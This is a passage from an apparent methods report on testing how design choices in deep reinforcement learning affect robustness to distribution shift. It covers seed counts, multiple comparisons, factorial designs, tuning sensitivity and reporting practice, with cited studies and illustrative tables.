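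3. Train several policies for each value, each with its own seed, and keep everything else the same.
4. Freeze the policies and run every one of them both in the training conditions and under each shift.
5. Report the nominal return and the return under each shift for every value, along with the variation between seeds.

If 10 observations turn out best, the builder should also try 20, because the best value may lie outside the range.

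Writing down the expected result matters because a large table nearly always contains something striking. Testing two alternatives to the default under eight shifts gives 16 comparisons. If history had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 56 percent chance that at least one passed the usual 5 percent significance test. The simplest correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to about 0.3 percent here.

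If the shifts are so small that every policy performs well, or so large that every policy fails, the experiment can't distinguish between the values of the design choice. A short trial with the default policy can find a useful range of sizes, as long as its results stay out of the final comparison. Testing several levels of severity, as Chen and colleagues did, also avoids relying on one size.

Averaging over shifts can hide the result that matters most. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) gives a small example from a benchmark where agents decide how many copies of an online service to run. A PPO agent trained on randomly varying traffic never violated its service target under constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic, but it had 13.7 violations under bursty traffic and 19.1 under sudden surges. Its average over the five conditions was 6.6, which isn't close to its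 result in any of them. SAC had 8.1 violations under bursty traffic, but it generally ran more copies of the service, so a fair comparison also has to report the cost.

### How many seeds

Extra test episodes can't replace extra training runs, so the builder has to decide how many seeds are enough. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained DQN on a small navigation task where about 5 percent of runs fail badly. Ten runs have a 60 percent chance of including no failures, in which case the average looks too high and the variation too small. With 30 runs, the chance is still 21 percent. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases, and note that the common rule of 30 has no clear justification.

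A confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is, and its width shrinks towards zero as runs are added. A tolerance interval estimates the range that contains a given share of the policies, such as 90 percent, and its width does not shrink to zero. Someone who will deploy a single policy needs to know that range, because that policy may fail even if the average is excellent.

The standard deviation can hide failures too. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 30 of 100 PPO runs failed to learn to swing up a pendulum, but the range within one standard deviation of the mean did not include them. In a simplified case where 70 policies score 800 and 30 score 0, the mean is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so the range runs from 193 to 927. That range leaves out every failed policy and includes scores that no policy reached.

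The paper proposes a measure based on percentiles instead:

$$\text{spread}=\frac{P_{95}-P_{5}}{M-m}$$

$P_5$ and $P_{95}$ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of the scores, and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest scores on the task. With a scale from 0 to 1,000, the spread in the example is 80 percent. The paper applies the measure to returns during training, but it would work equally well on the returns of frozen policies under a shift. The median needs to be reported too, because policies that all fail have a small spread. The measure also needs many runs, because with ten seeds the 5th percentile depends almost entirely on the worst one or two policies. In that case, it is better to plot all ten scores.

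Comparing two designs can take fewer runs if the runs are paired, so that both designs face the same random conditions. Patterson and colleagues recommend separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. With a single generator, a larger network uses more random numbers for its initial weights, which also changes the starting position of its first episode. In the robustness tests, every policy can face the same starting positions and sensor noise. If paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the comparison needs half as many runs as it would without pairing for the same precision. Pairing probably helps less during training, because small differences between networks soon lead to different data.

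### Whether to retune the other settings

Changing one design choice may require changing others. Suppose a larger network needs a lower learning rate, but the builder keeps the old one. The network then trains badly and does poorly under every shift, which looks like evidence that large networks are fragile.

Comparisons between algorithms show how much tuning can matter. Patterson and colleagues repeated a comparison from the original SAC paper on HalfCheetah, using 30 seeds. After they tuned DDPG for the task, it was competitive with SAC and probably better, although the original paper had reported much weaker results for it. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* found a similar reversal among algorithms that learn from recorded data. Across 49 datasets, IQL scored below BCQ with settings based on published ones, but above it after tuning. Both comparisons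 concern nominal performance, but testing under a shift would not remove the effect of tuning.

Retuning brings a problem of its own, because the builder has to decide what to tune for. Here are some invented scores:

| Network and learning rate | Nominal return | Return under shift |
|---|---|---|
| Small, tuned | 890 | 520 |
| Large, higher rate | 910 | 450 |
| Large, lower rate | 900 | 600 |

Tuning for nominal return selects the higher rate and makes the large network look less robust than the small one, while tuning for return under shift selects the lower rate and makes the large network look more robust. Both results are correct for the objective used in tuning. The finding that large networks are less robust when tuned for nominal return is therefore useful to people who tune that way but misleads others.

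It is best to report the comparison both with and without retuning the other settings. If the results differ, the effect depends on those settings, and the paper should name them. Every value of the design choice should get the same number of tuning trials, since the best of 50 attempts tends to beat the best of five even when the choice has no effect. It's often enough to retune the one or two settings obviously connected to the choice, as Bronars and colleagues did with action scales for each controller gain.

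### Varying several choices together

Changing one thing at a time can give the wrong answer even with perfect measurements. Suppose a builder is considering two changes to the walking robot, a longer history and randomized motor strength in training. The table gives invented returns under a shift that weakens the motors and adds a constant sensor error.

| Training physics | 1 observation | 10 observations |
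|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 500 | 400 |
| Randomized | 550 | 750 |

With one observation and fixed physics, the return is 500. A longer history alone lowers it to 400, because the extra observations only repeat the sensor error, while randomizing the physics alone raises it to 550. A builder who tests each change separately would therefore keep the randomization and reject the longer history. But the two changes together give 750, because a policy can use the history to detect a weak motor only if it was trained with weak motors.

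This dependence of one effect on another choice is an interaction, and its size here is

$$(750-550)-(400-500)=300$$

Averaging the two effects of a longer history gives $(-100+200)/2=50$, which is wrong both with randomization (200) and without it (-100). Testing the changes in sequence can work, but only if the builder adopts randomization first, because the longer history then adds 200. A builder who tests the longer history first will see it fail and may never test it again with randomization.

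Interactions are also harder to measure than simple effects, because they combine the errors of four averages instead of two. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 100 and each cell has ten seeds, the standard error is about 45 for the effect of history in one row and 63 for the interaction. An interaction of 300 would still be obvious, but one of 60 would not. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple effect takes twice as many seeds per cell.

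Online companies face the same problem when they run many experiments on one website. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) cites a large e-commerce company where many simultaneous experiments interacted, and ignoring the interactions often made the effect of a change look better than it was. A factorial design, which tests every combination of choices, can measure these interactions. But four choices with two values each have 15 separate effects and interactions, and five have 31, so classical factorial experiments usually stop at about four choices.

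### What a full design costs

Take five design choices with three values each, ten seeds per combination and eight shifts. A full design needs

$$3^5\times 10=2{,}430\text{ training runs}$$

$$2{,}430\times(1+8)=21{,}870\text{ evaluations}$$

The 1 in the second line is the evaluation in nominal conditions. Smaller designs give up some information:

| Design | Training runs | Evaluations | What it can miss |
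|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time from the default | 110 | 990 | All interactions |
| Balanced selection of 27 combinations | 270 | 2,430 | Confuses some interactions with simple effects |
| All combinations of two values per choice | 320 | 2,880 | A best value in the middle |
| All combinations of three values per choice | 2,430 | 21,870 | Values outside the three |

The full design has nine times as many evaluations as training runs, but evaluation takes much less compute overall. If each run trains for two million steps and each evaluation lasts 20 episodes of 1,000 steps, training takes 4.86 billion steps and evaluation takes 0.44 billion. Each evaluation step also takes less compute, since the program only runs the policy and doesn't update any network.

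Adding a ninth shift to the full design would take about 49 million more steps, or 1 percent of the training total, while adding a fourth value to one of the choices would take 810 more training runs and 1.62 billion steps. A team that has already trained a large set of policies can therefore test them under many shifts with little extra computation.

On a real robot, however, even a single one-minute trial for each of the 21,870 evaluations would take about 365 hours, before counting resets and repairs. A builder would have to narrow the choices in simulation first, but should keep some that scored equally there, since they may still differ on the robot.

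A full design also uses each run to estimate the effect of every choice. Each value of a choice appears in 81 combinations, so with ten seeds per combination, its average draws on 810 runs. Three seeds per combination would still leave 243 runs for each value and cut the total to 729. That would be enough to estimate most average effects, but not to judge how often a particular combination fails.

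### Measuring dependence on tuning

Even a good design produces a table that is hard to summarize. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a single number for how much an algorithm depends on tuning for each environment. Let $\Gamma(e,h)$ be the score in environment $e$ with settings $h$, rescaled so that different environments are comparable. Over a set $E$ of environments, the sensitivity is

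$$\Phi=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\max_h\Gamma(e,h)-\max_h\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Gamma(e,h)$$

The left term is the average score when each environment gets its own best settings. The right term is the average score when all environments share the best single set of settings.

They applied it to PPO and six versions of PPO that normalize some part of its data. They tried five values for each of four settings (the actor's and critic's learning rates, the entropy coefficient and GAE's $\lambda$), which gives 625 combinations. They ran each algorithm 200 times per combination in each of five simulated robot tasks, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of GPU time.

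No version both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three ways of normalizing the advantages, the credits that PPO assigns to actions, raised the score but made PPO more dependent on tuning. For two of them, sensitivity rose by more than the score. If researchers tuned these versions for each task and reported only the scores, they would show a clear improvement, but someone who had to use the same hyperparameter values for every task would benefit less.

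Adkins and colleagues add a second measure, the smallest number of settings that need tuning per environment to reach 95 percent of the fully tuned score. Two algorithms can have the same sensitivity even though one needs one setting tuned and the other needs four. Both measures depend on the choice of environments and on how finely the experiment divides each setting's range. Adding easy environments where any value works can make an algorithm look less sensitive.

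All of these scores come from training, so the experiment doesn't measure robustness. But the formula would also work with shifts in place of environments. In the motor example, the gains could be 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and the motor strengths 0.5 and 1.6. A builder who knows the motor in advance can choose 1.2 for the weak one and 0.8 for the strong one, for an average cost of 1.14. The best single gain for both is 0.8, with an average cost of 1.32. Not knowing the shift in advance therefore raises the average cost by 0.19. If this increase were close to zero, one gain would suit every shift and no compromise would be needed.

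### Shifts that arrive during operation

So far each policy has faced a constant shift from the start of the test. On a real machine, a shift may arrive halfway through or grow slowly, and equal average returns can hide one agent's steady decline. Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, therefore measure performance from episode to episode. They run two copies of each trained agent with the same seeds and introduce a shift for only one copy. The effect of the shift is

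$$(\text{shifted}_{\text{after}}-\text{shifted}_{\text{before}})-(\text{control}_{\text{after}}-\text{control}_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose the shifted copy falls from 900 points to 500, while the control falls from 900 to 850 because its battery is running down. The shift accounts for 350 of the 400 points the shifted copy lost. In a deterministic simulator, the two copies behave identically until the shift begins, so even a small difference afterwards must come from the shift. Fujimoto and colleagues use ten seeds by default and demonstrate the method with attacks on Atari images and with teams in which some agents suddenly get new partners.

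Their rule for ranking algorithms is less convincing. It ranks algorithms by their accumulated loss relative to their own controls, with smaller losses ranked higher. Like the generalization gap, it can therefore favour an agent that scores poorly throughout.

For cases where the experimenter can't control when shifts occur, Fujimoto and colleagues fit a trend to each agent's past returns and use it to forecast the next 100 episodes, with ranges that should contain 99 percent of future results. They count a difference between agents as significant only if the ranges don't overlap. For a frozen policy, the forecast is reliable only if conditions keep changing in the same way, as they may when a motor wears steadily but not when it breaks.

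### One part of the loop at a time

Wibowo and colleagues test each part of the loop separately by changing it during operation. Their agents learn to reach a target in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 of 400 episodes, the experimenters change either the starting side, the movement of the obstacles, the alignment of the agent's view, the size of the rewards, or the precision of the network's outputs, and learning continues. They also include a condition without any change, and run each condition with five seeds.

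They summarize each response in a "shift adaptation score" between 0 and 1:

$$\text{SAS}=\frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\frac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

$Z_{\text{end}}$ is the success rate at the end, and $Z_{\text{final}}$ is the average success rate after the shift, adjusted part of the way towards the average before it. The denominator penalizes slow recovery. It uses the recovery time $T_{\text{rec}}$, the length $H$ of the period after the shift, and the improvement $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ from the lowest point to the end.

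| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Misaligned view | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Rewards | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |
| Rounded outputs | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |

No algorithm adapts best to every change. DQN adapts best to moving obstacles, which harm PPO most, while PPO adapts best to a misaligned view. An experiment with only one of these changes could therefore make either algorithm look more robust, depending on the change. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a robustness claim should cover only the shifts tested. This is sound advice, even though many of the smaller differences here are within the variation between runs.

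A drawback of the adaptation score is that a design choice can raise it by improving only nominal performance. Because of the adjustment in $Z_{\text{final}}$, an agent whose average success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5 gets 0.63, while an agent that stays at 0.5 gets 0.50. This matters here because the agents had different success rates just before the shift, with DQN succeeding in 96 percent of episodes, A2C in 81 percent and PPO in 73 percent.

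The framework also measures the immediate effect of a shift, before any new learning, which is closer to this report's definition of robustness. In this experiment, that measure could barely detect a change, because each success rate is an average over the last 50 episodes and a single new episode can change it by at most 0.02. When DQN's view became misaligned, its measured drop was 0.016, although its success rate later fell to 0.17. To measure the immediate effect properly, one could save a copy of each policy at episode 250 and run the frozen copies for several hundred episodes, with and without the shift.

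### Separate shifts for choosing and reporting

Builders usually want to use the results to make a choice, such as which history length, learning rate or checkpoint to use. The shifts used to make this choice can't also give a fair estimate of how well the chosen policy will do. This problem affected the selection of settings and checkpoints in Li and colleagues' multi-agent study.

Choosing among seeds causes the same problem. When Patterson and colleagues repeated the SAC experiment with 30 seeds, the average was lower than in the original paper. To test whether seed selection could explain the difference, they kept only the best five seeds of each algorithm, and the resulting curves closely matched the published ones. If scores are normally distributed, the best five of 30 average about 1.4 standard deviations above the true mean.

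Choosing which tests to report can be just as misleading. *JumpStart* found that different subsets of its datasets ranked the same algorithms in conflicting orders, even when the subsets were as large as established benchmarks. Anyone who tests on 20 shifts and reports only the eight most favourable could probably make several design choices look helpful.

Builders should divide the shifts into two groups before training, one for making design choices and one for reporting results. The groups should differ in kind as well as size. If a builder chooses a history length with sensor noise of 0.10 and reports the result with noise of 0.12, the second test is nearly the same as the first. Choosing with sensor noise and weak motors, then reporting on delays and constant sensor errors, is a much harder test. It may also be unfair if the robot will never encounter delays, so the reporting group should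 contain only shifts that are plausible in use.

To support a claim about the design choice itself, the builder should also train new policies with the chosen value and with the default, using new seeds. With ten seeds each, this adds only 20 training runs. If disappointing results lead the builder to change the design and test it again, the reporting shifts have become part of the selection, and the next report needs new shifts.

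## Why papers report design choices only as settings

Many papers stop far short of the experiments described above, and some don't even state the values they used. *SoK* reviews 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity and counts how many give their hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the number of layers. Twenty-one papers gave none, 24 gave some, and 21 gave all of them.

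### What papers leave out

Every paper in that review had appeared in a leading venue or averaged more than ten citations a year, and the reviewers judged papers leniently when the evidence was unclear. Reporting in the rest of the field may therefore be worse.

Papers also left out details other than hyperparameters. Twenty-two did not make fully clear what information the agent's state contained, and 14 did not make its actions fully clear. Such details can affect results. *SoK* retrained an agent that searches for security flaws in websites. The original design gave several different attack strings the same description, so *SoK* added six numbers to the agent's input to distinguish them. The share of flaws found rose from 75 to 85 percent, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

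Bronars and colleagues found a similar gap in the large datasets of robot recordings that researchers use to train robots by imitation. The datasets they examined, DROID and several from the Open X-Embodiment collection, rarely state the controller gains. The robots' measured positions followed the commanded ones with little lag or overshoot, which suggests that the gains were stiff. Stiff gains have apparently become an unstated default, even though compliant, overdamped gains worked better in Bronars and colleagues' own imitation experiments.

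Some papers in neighbouring fields also leave out how their settings were chosen. *Systematic Literature Review on Application of Learning-based Approaches in Continuous Integration* (2024) covers 52 studies that apply machine learning to the automatic building and testing of software. Fourteen didn't report how they set their hyperparameters, 11 used trial and error, 10 kept a software library's defaults, and 4 took values from earlier papers. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) found that 41 of the articles it reviewed (73 percent) discuss tuning for the model they propose, but only 31 name the tuning method.

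These percentages aren't directly comparable, because *SoK* counts papers that state their values, while the other two reviews count papers that explain them. None of the three counts papers that vary a choice to see its effect under a shift. The closest evidence comes from *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, where Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) judge that most papers report only final values or a grid search, which tries every combination of a few values. They give no count, but they know the literature well, and their view is consistent with the figures from cybersecurity.

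### Studies that did vary design choices

Some researchers have studied these choices in detail, mostly to find out what makes training succeed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) changed one setting at a time in four algorithms, with five seeds each. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, PPO scored 2790 when the policy network had two hidden layers of 64 units, but only 61 when the layers had 400 and 300 units.

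With the larger network, each PPO update changed the policy about 34 times as much, measured by KL divergence. Henderson and colleagues suggest that it may need a different learning rate or update limit, so the result doesn't mean that large networks are bad for PPO. Their main finding is that one ordinary setting can determine whether an algorithm appears to work at all.

They also compared the settings that earlier papers used for the same algorithms. Some papers ran DDPG with two layers of 64 units and others with layers of 400 and 300, and some multiplied all rewards by 0.1. Two papers that each compare a new method with "DDPG" may therefore be using quite different agents for the comparison. Eimer and colleagues cite this study and one by Engstrom and colleagues (2020) as evidence that small changes to an algorithm or its code can greatly affect results.

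Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) ran probably the largest study of this kind for PPO and related algorithms, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated walking, running and hopping tasks. When they drew all the choices at random, hardly any agent learned, so they sorted the choices into eight groups and varied one group at a time, keeping the rest at values known to work. They included the learning rate in every group because they expected it to interact with many other choices.

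The most surprising result in "What Matters in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?" was that agents learned faster if their actions before training were small and hardly depended on the observation. Smaller starting weights in the policy's last layer were enough to raise the score on a simulated humanoid by 66 percent, yet papers rarely mention how they initialize the policy.

*Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports average reward and variation between seeds for over 33,000 experiments on a single task, setting the three gains of a pump controller in a simulated water treatment plant. SAC's default policy, which draws an action from a bell curve and squashes it into the permitted range, was among the least reliable options. Policies that used a beta distribution, which always stays within fixed limits, combined high reward with low variation. Changing the distribution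 often affected results more than changing the algorithm.

The studies disagree about which activation function works best. Henderson and colleagues found that ReLU or Leaky ReLU usually did, while Andrychowicz and colleagues found tanh best and ReLU worst. The difference may come from the other settings, which the first study mostly left at their defaults and the second varied alongside the activation function. The studies also disagree about how much settings interact. Eimer and colleagues found almost no complex interactions for PPO on two simple tasks, but Andrychowicz and colleagues warn that changing one choice alone can be misleading. Two simple tasks are a weak basis for ignoring that warning, especially since PPO collapsed with a larger network.

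Henderson, Andrychowicz, Shah and their colleagues all measured performance in the environment where the agents trained, so their results don't show which choices help when that environment changes. Shah and colleagues say that the choices that matter most may be different when equipment wears out or operating conditions change.

Andrychowicz and colleagues could have tested robustness with little extra computation. They already froze each policy every 100,000 steps and ran it for 100 episodes. Running another 100 episodes at the end of training under changed conditions, such as weaker motors, would have added at most 100,000 steps to each run of one or two million.

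### Possible reasons

Most of the evidence on why more researchers don't study their design choices comes from the contents of their papers, which reveal little about what they were thinking.

Authors may expect more credit for a new algorithm than for a finding about control frequency. Wolgast and Nieße (2025), in *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, reviewed research that uses reinforcement learning to run power grids cheaply and within safe limits. Most papers applied increasingly sophisticated algorithms to increasingly complex problems, and the only earlier study of environment design they found in this area was their own. The role of credit is an inference from what researchers publish.

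A focus on algorithms can also hide where an improvement comes from. *SoK* found that 15 of the 66 papers it reviewed did not clearly show that the trained agent did better than its environment's built-in capabilities would allow without learning. When *SoK* tested one environment for disguising malware, an agent that chose actions at random already did well. Much of the success came from the set of actions the designers had provided, which a paper would normally list as a setting.

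Patterson and colleagues suggest a more innocent explanation. They distinguish scientific studies, which try to explain how an algorithm behaves, from demonstrations, which show that something is possible. A demonstration needs only one working system, so its authors have little reason to test a different network. Problems arise when readers treat a demonstration as evidence about the algorithm in general.

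Standard benchmarks offer a more direct explanation for the lack of robustness results. If an agent trains and tests in the same conditions, a choice that matters only when conditions change appears to have no effect, as Cobbe and colleagues argued for regularization. Wolgast and Nieße note that strictly separating training from test data is common in supervised learning but not yet in reinforcement learning.

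*SoK* found a related problem in cybersecurity, where 23 of the 66 papers it reviewed (34.9 percent) failed to deal with changes that their task would involve in practice. Most often, they assumed that other parties, such as an attacker, would always behave in the same way. In *SoK*'s own test, a network defender scored -19.0 against the attacker it had trained with and -104.1 against a different one, where 0 is the best possible score. But this problem can't explain why so few papers study how their choices affect nominal return, which ordinary benchmarks do measure.

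Software libraries make design choices easy to miss. According to Shah and colleagues, most programs for continuous control calculate the actor's updates in the same way, often without offering an alternative. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the original PPO program limits by default how far the critic's estimates can move in one update. The PPO paper does not mention this limit, which made performance worse in their tests. Researchers sometimes even change the problem to suit the program. For example, they have added artificial states to tasks that have none so that they could use DDPG without changing its code.

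Relying on defaults can be reasonable. *High Per Parameter* (2022), a large study of conventional machine learning, concludes that tuning usually brings no huge gain over a library's defaults. Relying on them seems riskier in deep reinforcement learning. Eimer and colleagues varied the settings of DQN, SAC and PPO, and the worst value of a setting came within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. This overstates the risk, because a sensible default will usually be better than the worst value tested. But they found that recommended values typically don't transfer well to other environments. The software-testing review shows how often researchers in that field keep defaults, but none of these sources gives a comparable figure for reinforcement learning.

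The computation required is the best-measured obstacle to testing alternative settings. Eimer and colleagues point out that testing every combination of three values for each of seven settings takes 2,187 runs, even with one seed per combination. Li and colleagues' multi-agent study used around 230,000 GPU hours, and *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* used nearly a million. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tried to reduce computation by choosing settings on only four of its six environments, but the number of seeds needed to choose reliably cancelled the saving.

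The best automatic tuning tool that Eimer and colleagues tested needed at most 64 runs to match or beat settings that had originally taken 810 runs to find. However, a tuning tool mainly searches for one good combination and doesn't necessarily show what each choice does, so more efficient tuning may only produce better settings.

Computing demands also can't explain every omission, since shift tests need little computation once the policies exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Optimization of Pumps in Water Distribution Systems* (2020) leaves out information on how sensitive its results are to the settings "due to length considerations". The problem was apparently space, which an appendix could solve.

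Researchers may see some choices as engineering rather than as research questions. *Fill-and-Spill* (2024), which trains agents to operate a reservoir, fixes the network's structure in the code so that it doesn't count as a hyperparameter. Bronars and colleagues note that engineers still choose controller gains largely by rule of thumb. Both examples fit this explanation, but it too is an inference, and a survey of authors would test it better than reading more of their papers.

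### When a list of settings is enough

Experimenters have a good reason not to vary most settings. To find out whether one algorithm is better than another, they have to keep other things equal, and *Fill-and-Spill* gives this as its reason for using the same architecture throughout. Even studies of design choices have to fix something. Wolgast and Nieße, for example, vary 15 features of the environment but keep the learning algorithm and its settings the same.

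A complete list of settings, code details and evaluation methods also lets another team rebuild the agent and run the shift tests that the original paper left out. Henderson and colleagues call such full reporting the most important step towards reproducibility.

Such a list is enough for the claim that, with these settings and in this environment, one algorithm earned a higher return than another. But even that claim may not hold with other settings, as Henderson and colleagues' results for PPO and its predecessor TRPO show:

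| Policy network | PPO, Hopper | TRPO, Hopper | PPO, HalfCheetah | TRPO, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 and 64 units | 2790 | 2674 | 2201 | 1939 |
| 400 and 300 units | 61 | 2980 | -1180 | 1791 |

With the small network, the differences between the algorithms are within the margin of error, but with the large one, TRPO is far better. Each comparison looks fair because both algorithms use the same network, but a paper that reported only one comparison would mislead readers about the other.

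The amount of training data can also change how algorithms rank. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, found that an algorithm's rank with one amount of data does not reliably predict its rank with another, and argues that standard practice led a line of research to incorrect conclusions. A claim that one algorithm outperforms another therefore applies to a particular number of training steps, even if the paper mentions that number only in a table.

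A list of hyperparameters does not guarantee that someone else will get the same result. Henderson and colleagues ran three implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same settings, which scored 1939, 834 and 205. The implementations differed in details such as how they trained the critic, so replication may require the code.

Claims about deployment need different evidence. A team with one finished robot that nobody will modify can test it under the shifts it is likely to meet, without studying every choice behind it. But other teams will have different motors, slower computers or less money for training, and they can't learn from a list of settings which changes are safe. For example, other teams could copy the better policy for the four-legged robot of As and colleagues from a table that gave the number of parallel training environments as 8,192. But the table would not show that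 a policy trained with 128, which would save money, did much worse on the real robot despite a similar score in simulation.

### What a useful report would contain

*SoK* proposes a minimum list for every paper:

- the algorithm's own settings, such as the learning rate, discount factor and batch size
- the network's layers, their sizes and the activation functions
- the optimizer and its settings
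- the length of training, how often the agent updates and how many environments run in parallel

It separately asks for a full description of the states, actions, transitions and rewards. For a robot, this should include the control frequency, observation history, delays and controller gains. The paper should also say how the tested policy was chosen from the saved ones.

Eimer and colleagues would also have papers report where the values came from. If the authors copied them, the paper should name the source. If they tuned them, it should give the search range, method and budget, the score they tuned for, and the seeds they used for tuning and for the final test. The two sets of seeds should not overlap. On Acrobot, a simple task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, the best settings one tool found did more than four times worse on new seeds.

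Authors who want to make a claim about robustness should also vary one or two choices that their readers are likely to change, and test the resulting policies both in normal conditions and under a shift. An experiment in *SoK* shows how little space this takes. In its network-defence simulator, an attacker and a defender take turns, and the original version always lets the defender move first. Real attackers don't wait their turn, so the reviewers trained defenders with three different orders and tested each of them with all three:

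| Order in training | Test: attacker first | Test: defender first | Test: random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker first | -15.8 | -21.0 | -18.3 |
| Defender first | -72.7 | -17.2 | -45.5 |
| Random order | -28.4 | -19.9 | -24.6 |

An entry for this choice in a paper could read:

> **Turn order in training.** The simulator's default is defender first. We also tried attacker first and a random order. Agents trained with the attacker first scored -15.8 when the order stayed the same and -21.0 when we reversed it. Agents trained with the defender first scored -17.2 and -72.7. We recommend training with the attacker first if the order in use is uncertain. This result applies only to one simulator and to changes in turn order.

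If the paper had listed only "defender moves first" and a score of -17.2, readers would have no reason to suspect a problem. Training with a random order, the obvious remedy, did clearly worse than training with the attacker first in two of the three tests and about equally well in the other. The entry should also give the number of seeds and say whether the authors retuned the other settings for each order, since agents that train with a random order may need more training steps.
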